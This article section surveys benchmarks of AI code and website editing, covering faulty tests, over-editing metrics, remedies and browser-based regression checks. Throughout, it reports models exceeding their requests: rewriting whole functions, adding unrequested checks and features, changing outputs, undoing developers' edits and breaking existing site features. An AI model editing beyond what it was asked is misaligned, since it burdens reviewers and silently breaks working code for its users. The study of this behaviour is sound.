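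### Tests that reject correct edits

EDIT-Bench's core set includes 15 problems that none of the 40 models solved. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the twelve best models' attempts at each and concluded that the models were at fault on only four of the problems. They blame the benchmark for the other 11, although their detailed list includes only eight of these.

The clearest case is problem 30, where one test requires the program to accept 5 as the sum 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7. Seven of the twelve models returned the correct answer and failed. In problem 53, a model recorded errors the way Python's developers recommend, but the test searched the source code for a different function name. Problem 83 needs a file that the test environment never copies into place. The Chinese instruction in problem 32 contains a word that can mean either "function" or "functionality". All twelve models extended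 the existing loop, but the tests checked for a new function.

*SAFEdit* separately found such faults and removed 40 of 485 tasks because of malformed tests, missing software or results that changed from run to run.

The effect on the scores is easy to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72 of the 108 core problems. If 11 of the problems are impossible, even a perfect model could solve only 97, and Claude Sonnet 4's score on those would be

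$$\frac{72}{97} \approx 74\%$$

instead of 67%. With the eight faults that the list describes, it would be 72%. A weak-looking score of 67% is therefore partly a property of the test. This correction covers only the problems that every model failed. A test that rejects some correct solutions and accepts others would lower scores too, and it would not show up in this count.

The four real failures are more informative about the models. In problem 24, ten of the twelve models marked the code as asynchronous, meaning it can do other work while it waits, but left in a web request that still blocks everything. In problem 94, the best model corrected 83 of 84 violations of Python's style guide and overcorrected the last one. Problem 9 is the `save_table` request that led five models to delete `print_table`. The remaining problem needed a structural repair, but the models changed only a few lines.

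### Tests that accept wrong edits

A typical EDIT-Bench problem has four tests, and 14 problems have only one. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured how much of the code these tests run. The benchmark does not publish correct solutions, so they used model-written solutions that had passed, and got 91 of them running. For the median problem, the tests ran only 40% of the statements in the file. In 39 of the 91, the tests ran less than three quarters of the changed lines.

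Low coverage can be acceptable, because a test may check a program's output without running every line, or inspect the code's structure. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur judged that 35 of these 39 test suites had low coverage for such reasons and that the other four were inadequate. In problem 87, the user wants a square on the screen to change colour and stay inside the window. One test looks for a fill colour, but the original blue square already has one. Another moves the square, but never near the edge. In problem 29, two tests have the same name, so the second silently replaces the first, the one that would have run the changed function.

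The bigger weakness is in testing whether the surrounding code is preserved. About 23 of these 39 low-coverage suites (59%) would miss changes outside the requested region. This is an AI model's judgement, which the audit did not confirm by deliberately breaking the surrounding code.

The audit doesn't measure how much this inflates the scores. For comparison, it cites a 2023 experiment by Jiawei Liu and colleagues on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Adding more tests lowered the scores of several leading models by 19% to 29% and changed their order. Thin tests can rank the wrong model first because they accept faulty code that fuller tests would reject. Impossible tests lower every model's score but don't change the order.

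CanItEdit guards against many of these faults. Cassano and colleagues checked that each test suite failed the old code, passed a reference solution, and ran every line of that solution. A reference solution would have exposed the bad arithmetic in problem 30 and the missing file in problem 83, because no code could have passed those tests. The check on the old code is designed to catch faults like the one in problem 52 of EDIT-Bench, where the original broken code can still appear to pass. CanItEdit also has a median of 13 tests per problem. Running a line doesn't prove that its result is right, but a deleted function is much more likely to cause a failure when the tests run the whole program.

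CanItEdit's tests are more trustworthy than EDIT-Bench's for judging whether a model will break existing code. But its requests are less realistic, because its problems are short exercises that few users would send to an assistant.

### Single edits by the models of 2026

Newer models succeed more often on the tests that include them. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired about 91% of the planted faults in *When Models Edit Too Much*, and coding agents from late 2026 complete about 95% of individual requests in tests that consist of a series of requests.

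The most detailed recent results come from *3DCodeEdit* (October 2026). Its 108 programs have a median length of 440 lines and draw 3D objects, such as chairs and buildings, in the graphics software Blender. For each of 2,592 tasks, a model receives a program and an instruction and returns the complete edited program, as in EDIT-Bench. The model cannot see what its code draws. An AI judge then compares pictures of the object before and after the edit, using a checklist with an item for each requested change and one for keeping the rest of the object intact. The edit succeeds only if every item passes.

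| Edit | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | Mean of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one attribute, such as the height of a part | 96.5% | 95.6% | 82.9% |
| Rebuild one part | 76.9% | 71.3% | 43.5% |
| Rebuild two parts | 64.4% | 65.3% | 32.0% |
| Reorganise the structure | 58.6% | 59.3% | 24.6% |
| Redesign in another style | 52.5% | 57.6% | 16.8% |
| Build a scene around the object | 70.8% | 65.7% | 22.5% |
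| All edits | 69.9% | 69.1% | 37.1% |

Small edits nearly always succeed, while structural edits fail about two times in five, so an overall score of about 70% is not a good estimate for either kind. Claude Opus 5.5's programs ran and produced a picture in 99.3% of cases, so almost all its failures were programs that ran but drew the wrong picture.

These figures don't transfer directly to web pages. Writing code for a shape without seeing it requires spatial reasoning, which adding a sort button does not. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human on 90.4% of checklist items, and tasks average nearly five items, any one of which can fail a correct edit if wrongly rejected. The judge evaluates only images, so its scores don't reflect whether the model left the underlying code messy.

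On a sample of 312 tasks, the best score among released models rose from 9.0% in November 2024 to 40.1% in March 2026, and then to 67.6% within six months. EDIT-Bench's published scores all predate that last jump, so they probably understate what current models can do with the same requests.

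## Do models change more than they were asked to?

Some models over-edit, changing far more code than a request needs. In one example from *When Models Edit Too Much*, a Python function has an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass all five tests, but a reviewer of GPT-5.4's fix has to read 60 new lines instead of one, and any of the 60 could change behavior that the tests don't cover.

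Among the other models given the same function, those that passed on all five attempts inserted a median of 2 to 60 lines per repair, depending on the model.

### Measuring an edit against a known fix

Judging whether an edit is too large requires knowing how small it could have been. Nobody knows this for the shop's sort button, because there are many reasonable ways to write one. *When Models Edit Too Much* avoids this problem by adding faults to working code. It takes 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with reference solutions and tests, and plants one or two small faults in each solution, such as `<=` in place of `<` or a list index that is off by one. Each faulty version must fail the original tests. Undoing the planted faults is then the known minimal repair.

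The functions average about ten executable lines, and half of the repairs change a single Python token, such as a name, operator or bracket. The model returns the whole function, so the edit format does not prevent it from changing other lines.

Let $C$ be the faulty code, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d(X, Y)$ is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn $X$ into $Y$, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess edit distance is

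$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C).$$

Suppose the shop's sorting function has 400 tokens, and deleting 4 of them fixes a fault. The known repair has a distance of $4/400 = 0.01$. A model instead replaces 160 tokens, and its version also passes. Its distance is $160/400 = 0.40$, so the excess is 0.39. If the model had added 160 tokens and kept the old ones, the longer version would have 560 tokens and the distance would be about $160/560 \approx 0.29$. The measure therefore gives a somewhat lower distance for adding code than for rewriting the same number of tokens.

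A short patch can also make code harder to follow, for example by wrapping it in nested conditions. The second measure, added cognitive complexity, is meant to detect this. Cognitive complexity rises with every branch or loop, and rises faster when one is nested in another. The added complexity is the score of the model's repair minus that of the known repair. Both measures apply only to repairs that pass the tests.

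Developers usually find repairs with less excess distance easier to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In the pairs where a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time and less added complexity 72.7% of the time. A large excess isn't always a fault. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

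### How much the models differ

The table shows results for models that reason before they answer. In the last two columns, the request also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess distance | Added complexity | Pass@1, asked to preserve | Excess distance, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
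| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 2.31 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

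GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which an earlier blog version of the study also tested, are near opposite ends of the table. Excess fell in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 still had four times as much as Claude Opus 4.7. The study doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduces the excess. GPT-5.4 had a larger excess with reasoning (0.39) than without (0.33), while reasoning made almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.2. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

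Difficulty alone doesn't explain over-editing either. Of the fault types most associated with over-editing, errors in the bounds of a slice (a selected stretch of a list) had both the highest pass rate, 87.4%, and the largest excess, 0.353. The paper attributes this to the model treating a wrong index as a sign of missing checks, and therefore treating the surrounding code as suspect too.

### What the extra code does

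To see what models add, *When Models Edit Too Much* examined a larger set of 10,000 repairs by five frontier models. Of these, 8,195 passed, and 530 of those had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 gave each of these oversized repairs one or more labels, without being told which model wrote it.

Defensive checks and fallbacks appeared in 64.2% of the oversized repairs. In one, GPT-5.5 only needed to correct a condition so that a function accepted numeric strings, but it also added code to parse JSON, handle lists and catch new kinds of error. In 63.2% of the oversized repairs, the model solved the task again from scratch instead of correcting the existing solution. Extra features appeared in 23.6%, such as an unrequested legend, grid and mean lines on a plot.

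The most worrying group is the 34.7% that changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, the model changed a function that wrote one record per line so that it wrote a single JSON array. The tests passed, but any other program that reads the file line by line would fail. Thin tests miss regressions like this, as the audit of EDIT-Bench found for changes outside the requested region.

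Some smaller edits also changed outputs. The paper labelled the other passing repairs too, and gives the shares for each range of excess. Combined, these shares imply that roughly one in five of all 8,195 passing repairs changed an output or side effect, and most of those had an excess below 0.5. The estimate is rough because five AI models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

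### How many of the changed lines were necessary?

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants faults in working programs, but it counts changed lines. Edit precision is the share of changed lines that were necessary for the repair, and recall is the share of faults that the model fixed. If a program has two one-line faults and a model fixes both but changes ten lines, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. To allow for other solutions, the scoring credits up to two extra lines per fault if the model's fix depends on them.

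To judge each fault separately, the benchmark combines the model's edit for that fault with the reference edits for all the others. If the result passes the tests, the benchmark counts the fault as fixed. A model can therefore get credit for one good repair in a program that still fails overall.

The main set has 5,751 programs with one to four faults each, and the prompt asks for minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs, but its precision was only 39.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning passed on 79.0%, with a precision of 45.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about as often with precision above 71%, so a high pass rate doesn't require wholesale rewriting. All nine models' scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary mix of faults, because the benchmark excludes 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine repaired perfectly.

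Newer models did better on a second set, which has 484 programs with faults that span several lines. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a precision of 77.8%. GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%), but its precision was lower, at 60.9%.

Running the tests and trying again raised pass rates but did not make the edits more precise. Even Claude Code, which could see the tests and the errors, reached only about 50% on a sample from the main set. Models seem to respond to a failed test by rewriting more code.

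Some of this rewriting introduces new errors. In a sample of failed repairs with at least some correct edits, 39.2% fixed every planted fault but failed because the model added a new error.

### Editing someone else's code

Developers switch between assistants, so an assistant may have to edit code that a different model wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the size of edits. Five models each wrote their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects. Each model then made the same requested change to every version, including its own. For each task, the smallest of the five edits scored 0 and the largest scored 1.

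The four open models usually changed their own code less than code written by other models. Qwen3.5, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on code by the others. This pattern held in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, did not show this pattern, and no larger commercial model was tested. The comparison includes edits that failed their tests, and at least one model's edits failed most of the time, so the results reflect the models' editing habits more than the quality of usable edits.

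Models sometimes undo people's edits too. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested how well models could infer the changes that developers make to AI-written code. Frontier models edited 3.5 lines unnecessarily on average. In 71% of their errors, they replaced the developer's edit with the original AI version. For the shop's owner, this would mean correcting a label by hand and finding the old one restored after the next request.

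### Do agents in real projects over-edit?

Fixing planted faults in short functions doesn't closely resemble daily work, where an agent can explore a project and run its tests, and where a feature request has no single smallest solution to compare with. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured unneeded changes without a known minimal fix. They split each successful patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They graded developers' patches the same way.

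The data cover 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, all run in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 88.7% of the models' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, and only three, all Gemini Flash models, left clearly more.

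The comparison depends on how much the tests check. When Goel and colleagues added a second check, which ran the code on more inputs, agents fell 4.5 points behind developers. That check uses the developer's patch as a reference, so it may favour developers. The safest reading is that agents and developers leave similar amounts of unneeded code when they fix bugs, which is a much better result for agents than the function-level studies suggest.

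It also supports the objection that some extra changes are useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the finished code, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%. Many reviewers would welcome those tests. The unneeded code is harder to defend as tidying, which shouldn't change behaviour. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers probed, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on some inputs. The owner may want a stricter check, but someone still has to decide that.

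Feature requests leave more room for unneeded edits. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks that mostly add features, code made up 58% of the extra edits. Judging by the tests, about a fifth of the code blocks in the models' patches were unneeded, similar to the share in developers' patches. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (the rank correlation between success and the share of needed code was −0.59). A team that chooses its model by success rate alone may therefore have more unneeded code to review.

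*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined successful agent patches that were longer than the human solution. Two AI judges found wordy code in around 60% of them and changes beyond the task in 50–65%. They found overly defensive code in 20–30%, far less than in the oversized repairs of planted faults. The labels and selection rules differ between the two sets, but it is plausible that models add more defensive checks to an isolated function than to a project where the surrounding code shows what the inputs look like.

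Goel and colleagues studied only patches that passed, so the evidence on agents doesn't include patches that failed because an unrequested change broke a working feature.

### Asking for smaller edits

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original code. *When Models Edit Too Much* tested this by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a request that ordinarily ended with "Fix and complete my function". The addition lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 model settings and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. As the table above shows, the models that over-edited most had the most room to improve. Pass@1 also rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, which suggests that some of the unrequested changes had been breaking the code.

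Stronger wording can reduce excess edits further. With Qwen3-14B, a request for the smallest possible patch cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.035, and a limit of three changed lines cut it to 0.024. Neither lowered the pass rate. A three-line limit suits a one-line fault but would rule out most new features.

Without such an instruction, precision can be much lower than benchmark figures suggest. When *Precise Debugging Benchmark* let models debug freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. Someone who types only "fix this" is likely to get these less precise edits.

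Asking for minimal changes doesn't work everywhere. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the request lowered GPT-4's pass@1 from 69.5% to 56.0% on Verilog, a language for designing circuits, although it helped slightly on Python. Zhong and colleagues gave the small model Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone and saw no consistent reduction. Goel and colleagues, citing *Refine After Generation* (2026), report that such prompts "barely help" in whole projects. The request is easy to add, but a team should compare the size of its own patches with and without it.

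### Training models to change less

Training can also make over-editing worse. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a complete rewrite gets the same reward as a one-line fix. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with such a reward, and then with one that also penalised large edits. The "minimal" columns give the share of attempts that passed with an edit no larger than the reference repair.

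| Training | Python, pass@1 | Python, minimal | Verilog, pass@1 | Verilog, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone made the model better at passing tests but much worse at leaving code alone. The edit-aware reward reversed the over-editing without lowering the pass rate. Its penalty is small and applies only once most attempts at a problem succeed (at least 80% in the Python setting with the best pass rate). Until then, the model is trained only to find a repair that works.

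*When Models Edit Too Much* trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with a harsher reward. A passing repair earned 0.1 minus its excess distance and a failed one earned −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. On kinds of fault absent from training, the model passed 78.2% of the time with an excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when it was rewarded for correctness alone. When trained to imitate minimal repairs directly, it fixed 93.2% of the kinds of fault it had seen in training but only 45.8% of new kinds, apparently because it had learned to undo particular faults.

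Penalising edits can also teach a model to do too little. Zhong and colleagues trained models with a reward for small edits multiplied by a reward for code that builds and passes tests. This roughly halved the size of Olmo3 7B's edits, and the model passed more tasks on code written by other models. But it returned the code unchanged in about 20% of cases, and it often failed to rename an identifier throughout the function. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

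### Trimming the patch afterwards

Excess code can also be removed after the agent has finished. *Refine After Generation* passes the completed patch to a small model trained to refine it. Goel and colleagues tested two methods that need no extra model. In the first, the agent has to justify every change in its patch and drop the ones it can't justify. This removed 35.5% of the unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified but broke 1.8% of the patches. The second method automatically undoes each block and leaves it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still pass. It removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks but broke 10.9% of the patches, mostly by deleting new behaviour that neither set of tests covered. Asking the agent to justify its changes is therefore safer for everyday use.

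## How often do changes to an existing website succeed without breaking it?

A change to a website is hard to grade because people judge it by looking at the page and using it. On the shop's page, a correct edit and one that removed the contact form's script look identical until someone presses the send button. Researchers have graded edited pages by comparing them with other pages, asking an AI model to judge them, and running checks in a live browser. These methods detect different failures, so a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the others.

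### Grading by similarity

Truong, Xiao and Huo (2025), in *Envisioning Future Interactive Web Development*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,150 examples of edited web pages, a dataset they call Instruct4Edit. To compare it with other models, they measured how closely a screenshot of each edited page resembled a screenshot of the original. One of their measures is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two images patch by patch:

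$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{2 m_x m_y + a}{m_x^2 + m_y^2 + a} \times \frac{2 c_{xy} + b}{v_x + v_y + b}$$

Here $x$ is a patch of the original page and $y$ is the same patch of the edited page. Each patch has an average brightness $m$ and a variance $v$, $c_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $a$ and $b$ are small constants. If a model returns the page unchanged, then $m_x = m_y$ and $c_{xy} = v_x = v_y$, so both fractions equal 1 and the model gets a perfect score.

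Comparing a screenshot of the result with one of a correctly edited page would not help much. Suppose the screenshot of the shop's page measures 1,280 by 2,000 pixels and the sort button 140 by 40, or about 0.2% of the image. If the button fits into empty space on the correct page, a page without it differs only in those pixels. A model that puts a working button on its own line pushes the whole table down, and could score lower than a model that did nothing.

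Truong and colleagues also had people judge whether each of 50 edits did what the instruction asked:

| Model | SSIM with the original page | Edits that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Instruct4Edit | 0.952 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.883 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-VL, also given a screenshot | 0.764 | 36% |

The trained model has the highest similarity by a clear margin, but people accepted one edit fewer from it than from GPT-4o-mini. Low similarity is more informative, since the two models with the lowest SSIM also had the fewest accepted edits. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-VL repeated the entire page several times. A team can therefore use screenshot comparison in its own tests as a warning of unexpected changes, but it can't show that an edit worked.

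Comparing code has a different weakness, which is that an edit can work and still score badly. *WebMMU* (2025) contains 1,602 requests to edit web pages, written in English, Spanish, German and French. It compares each model's edit with an expert's, using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and TreeBLEU, a related measure of code structure. Two programmers could both write a working sort button for the shop with hardly a line in common.

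For this reason, *WebMMU* also has GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how well an edit matches the reference's behavior. Experts checked a sample of these ratings and agreed with 91% of them. None of the models tested produced a patch that people could use without fixing it by hand, including the strongest ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt asked for diffs instead of complete files, so some of these failures are probably mistakes in writing the diff.

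### Asking a model to judge the edit

A judge model can accept solutions that look nothing like the reference edit. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to grade 359 editing tasks, part of a set of 900 that also covers building and repairing pages. The editing requests come from people who made web pages with the AI services v0 and Vue0 and then asked for changes. Five doctoral students kept only clear requests that the service had carried out very well, so each task has a good reference edit. Most requests concern appearance, such as text, colour, position or size.

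GPT-4o scored each edited page from 0 to 10, and people confirmed 95.5% of its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best of the nine models:

| Page written with | Judge's score | Edits that compiled | Overlap with the reference edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| React | 8.2 | 100% | 0.56 |
| Vue | 8.4 | 98% | 0.60 |
| Angular | 8.0 | 91% | 0.77 |
| Plain HTML and CSS | 9.2 | not measured | 0.59 |

React, Vue and Angular are frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for building web pages. To measure the overlap, Xiao and colleagues compared the set $A$ of changes in the reference with the set $B$ of changes that the model made:

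$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the reference changes four places in the code and a model changes those four plus three others, the overlap is $4/7 \approx 0.57$.

Xiao and colleagues conclude from the low overlap that the main difficulty in editing is finding the right code to change. Their review of a sample of a quarter of the results suggests a somewhat broader problem, since the most common editing failures were unnecessary changes, partial edits and wrong edits. The model in the example above found every right place but scored 0.57 because it also changed three others. A different but valid solution would also lower the overlap, which may explain why the judge gave the same edits over 8 out of 10.

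The tasks in *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) are much larger. This benchmark, released in April 2026, has 1,526 tasks, of which 600 are edits to 50 website prototypes and their multi-page versions. A request might be for a shopping cart, a login system or a table that users can sort, filter and edit. The shop's sort button would be a small part of such a table. The median edit changed between 646 and 1,976 lines, depending on the model.

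Each model answers once, in search-and-replace blocks. The harness applies the blocks that match, opens the site in a browser and takes screenshots. Claude Opus 4.5 then judges the result from the request, the old code, the patch, any error messages, and the screenshots from before and after. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Change is in the right place and runs | Old and new features work | Appearance is right |
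|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.9 | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 69.5 | 65.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 66.0 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 27.7 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

These scores measure quality, so 65.8 doesn't mean that about 66% of the edits worked. Claude Opus 4.5 is both the judge and the top-scoring model, which would be a concern if its scores differed much from people's. On a sample of 200 results, its editing scores had a 0.94 correlation with human scores, and the two sets of scores ranked the models in nearly the same order.

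The scores also depend on how the site is written. On a smaller set of tasks completed in each framework, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.5 for working features in plain HTML, 49.1 in React and 38.3 in Vue. Lei and colleagues suggest that plain pages leave less room for error because they need no build tools or framework syntax. The higher score for plain HTML does not apply to the many commercial sites that use a framework.

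Missing features accounted for 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's editing errors and incomplete ones for another 30%. The judge can notice a missing feature much more easily than a broken one, so these figures don't show that models rarely break existing features. It never clicks anything, and its instructions call visual results the primary sign of success. If an edit deleted the script behind the shop's contact form, both screenshots would show a normal form, and the judge would have to spot the loss in the patch. The score for working features also combines old features with new ones, so it isn't a regression rate.

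### Recording the website before the edit

*ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses fixed checks in a live browser instead of a judge. It has 320 Change tasks, which modify existing websites, and 80 Build tasks, which construct a site in stages. The websites come from public repositories and range from plain HTML pages to React, Vue and PHP projects.

Before writing a request, the researchers ran the website and recorded how it behaved. Each recording covers a page, a screen size and the actions that led to that point. For the shop, one recording might be the product page on a phone after a customer has typed "lamp". The order of actions matters because the same page should look different with one item in the cart than with an empty cart. The recordings include screenshots, the page's structure and the names of its controls. The researchers also recorded states that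 the request doesn't mention but that share data, styling or code with the part to be changed.

For each task, a reference solution then had to pass every check, and a plausible wrong solution had to fail at least one. Wrong solutions included a control that looks real but does nothing, a layout too wide for one screen size, and an edit that drops an existing page. One task is to add a card beside a shop's product grid. Its wrong solution keeps the products and prices but loses the card's background and the tint of the basket badge, and it fails the checks. All 479 tasks the researchers prepared met both conditions, and 400 of them became the benchmark.

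As in CanItEdit, the reference solutions rule out impossible tests like those in EDIT-Bench, but the checks may still wrongly pass or fail solutions the researchers did not think to try.

During a run, a simulated user reveals the request in stages, about six on average for a Change task. The model receives part of the source code and replies with edits. The harness applies them, builds the site, runs the checks in a browser and reports any failures. The model has up to 12 turns to complete each stage. The checks for a completed stage stay active until the run ends, so a later edit that breaks that stage counts as a regression.

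The final verdict uses 19 checks. Twelve cover the requested work, including its text, page structure and response to clicks. Six test for damage to the rest of the site, such as missing protected text, sideways scrolling and browser errors. The last compares screenshots, but Wu and colleagues leave it out of their main damage figures because it doesn't control how far the page has scrolled.

### What the completed changes broke

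The 13 models produced 6,979 valid runs on the Change tasks. Of these, 674 (9.7%) passed all 12 checks on the requested work. Of those 674 runs, 484 also passed the six checks on the rest of the site, which is 6.9% of all valid runs.

The other published figures have different denominators:

| Result | Runs | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the rest of the site fails at the end | 190 | 674 Change runs that completed the request | 28.2% |
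| The run broke a browser state it had already passed | 73 | the same 674 | 10.8% |
| The run broke such a state or something that worked in the original site | 107 | 586 of the 674, where the original site could be tested | 18.3% |
| Clicks and other actions fail although the page structure is right | about 390 | 1,322 runs with the right structure | 29.5% |
| Every stage and every check passes, with no regression on the way | 198 | all 8,737 Change and Build runs | 2.3% |

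The 28.2% includes sites that had the same fault before the model edited them, so it is not the share of edits that broke something. Of the 190 runs, 35 also broke a state that they had passed earlier. Wu and colleagues could test the original site for 126 of the remaining 155. In 50 of these, the model had broken something that used to work. In the other 76, every check that failed at the end had already failed on the original site.

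The 10.8% counts only confirmed breakages, but the model often repaired them. Of the 73 runs, 38 ended with all six checks on the rest of the site passing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 modified a dental practice's website over ten stages. Checks that had passed earlier failed eleven times along the way, but the model had fixed every failure by the end. The final site was good, although stopping halfway could have left it broken. This kind of replay matters even more when features accumulate over many requests.

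The best estimate of confirmed damage is 18.3%, which covers both states that the run had passed earlier and checks that the original site passed. In 13.3% of the 586 runs, the model caused such damage and the finished site still failed a check. In one of these runs, MiniMax-M3 repaired a category filter as requested, but the browser then reported errors that the original site did not have. The filter showed the right items, so a user trying it would not have noticed the errors.

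Even this estimate is uncertain, because all 66 runs that damaged the original site either made a page scroll sideways or caused browser errors. When the researchers retested 13 of the original sites on a rebuilt machine, 15% of the verdicts changed, and many of those changes involved these two checks. The verdicts changed in both directions, so they don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Both checks can also miss serious losses, such as the shop's dead contact form, which causes no sideways scrolling and need not produce a browser error.

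The damage rate was higher when Wu and colleagues included runs that did not complete the request. In 43.9% of all Change runs with a testable original site, the edited site failed a check that the original had passed. Many of these runs left a page that would not load. A user would probably reject such an edit at once, while the damage in the completed runs is easier to miss.

The 29.5% measures a different failure, the "dead button" from the shop example. One *ProductWebBench* task detects it by making the browser click a filter called "Launch" and checking that the page then shows "Showing 2 of 5" instead of "Showing 5 of 5". A filter that only changes colour fails. The figure comes from the 1,322 runs where the page structure was right, whether or not the rest of the request was complete. A test that checked only structure would have accepted a broken feature in about three in ten of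 these runs.

Models that passed more checks overall were not clearly less likely to break their own earlier work. GPT-5.5 passed the largest share of checks but also had the highest rate of broken earlier states, at 20.7% of its completed runs. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. Part of the difference may arise because a model that completes more stages has more finished work to break. The models also completed different tasks, and each rate is based on only 32 to 80 runs. For these reasons, the rates can't establish that GPT-5.5 edits less carefully.

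### Why so few runs passed everything

Averaged over each model's runs, the share of fully successful tasks ranged from 1.25% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.50% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures combine Change and Build tasks. The range is too narrow to rank the models well, so the share of individual checks passed and the share of stages completed are more useful:

| Model | Whole tasks | Stages completed | Checks passed |
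|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.50% | 41.7% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.25% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.93% | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.75% | 42.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.62% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.25% | 34.9% | 52.4% |

Requiring 19 checks to pass at once is very demanding. If they were independent and each passed with probability $p$, a run would pass them all with probability $p^{19}$. Even a 50% success rate would require

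$$p = 0.5^{1/19} \approx 0.964,$$

or 96.4% on every check. With $p = 0.6$, the chance would be about 0.006%. The real success rates are far higher than that because failures cluster. A page that won't load fails many checks together, while a run that goes well tends to pass most of them.

A whole-task success also requires the model to complete every stage and never break an earlier one, even temporarily. Of the 259 runs that ended with a site passing all 19 checks, only 198 counted as successes. One of the other 61 was Hunyuan 3 Preview's work on a designer's portfolio. A user who saw only the finished site might well have been satisfied, but the model had not completed the first stage or two of the later rounds of revision.

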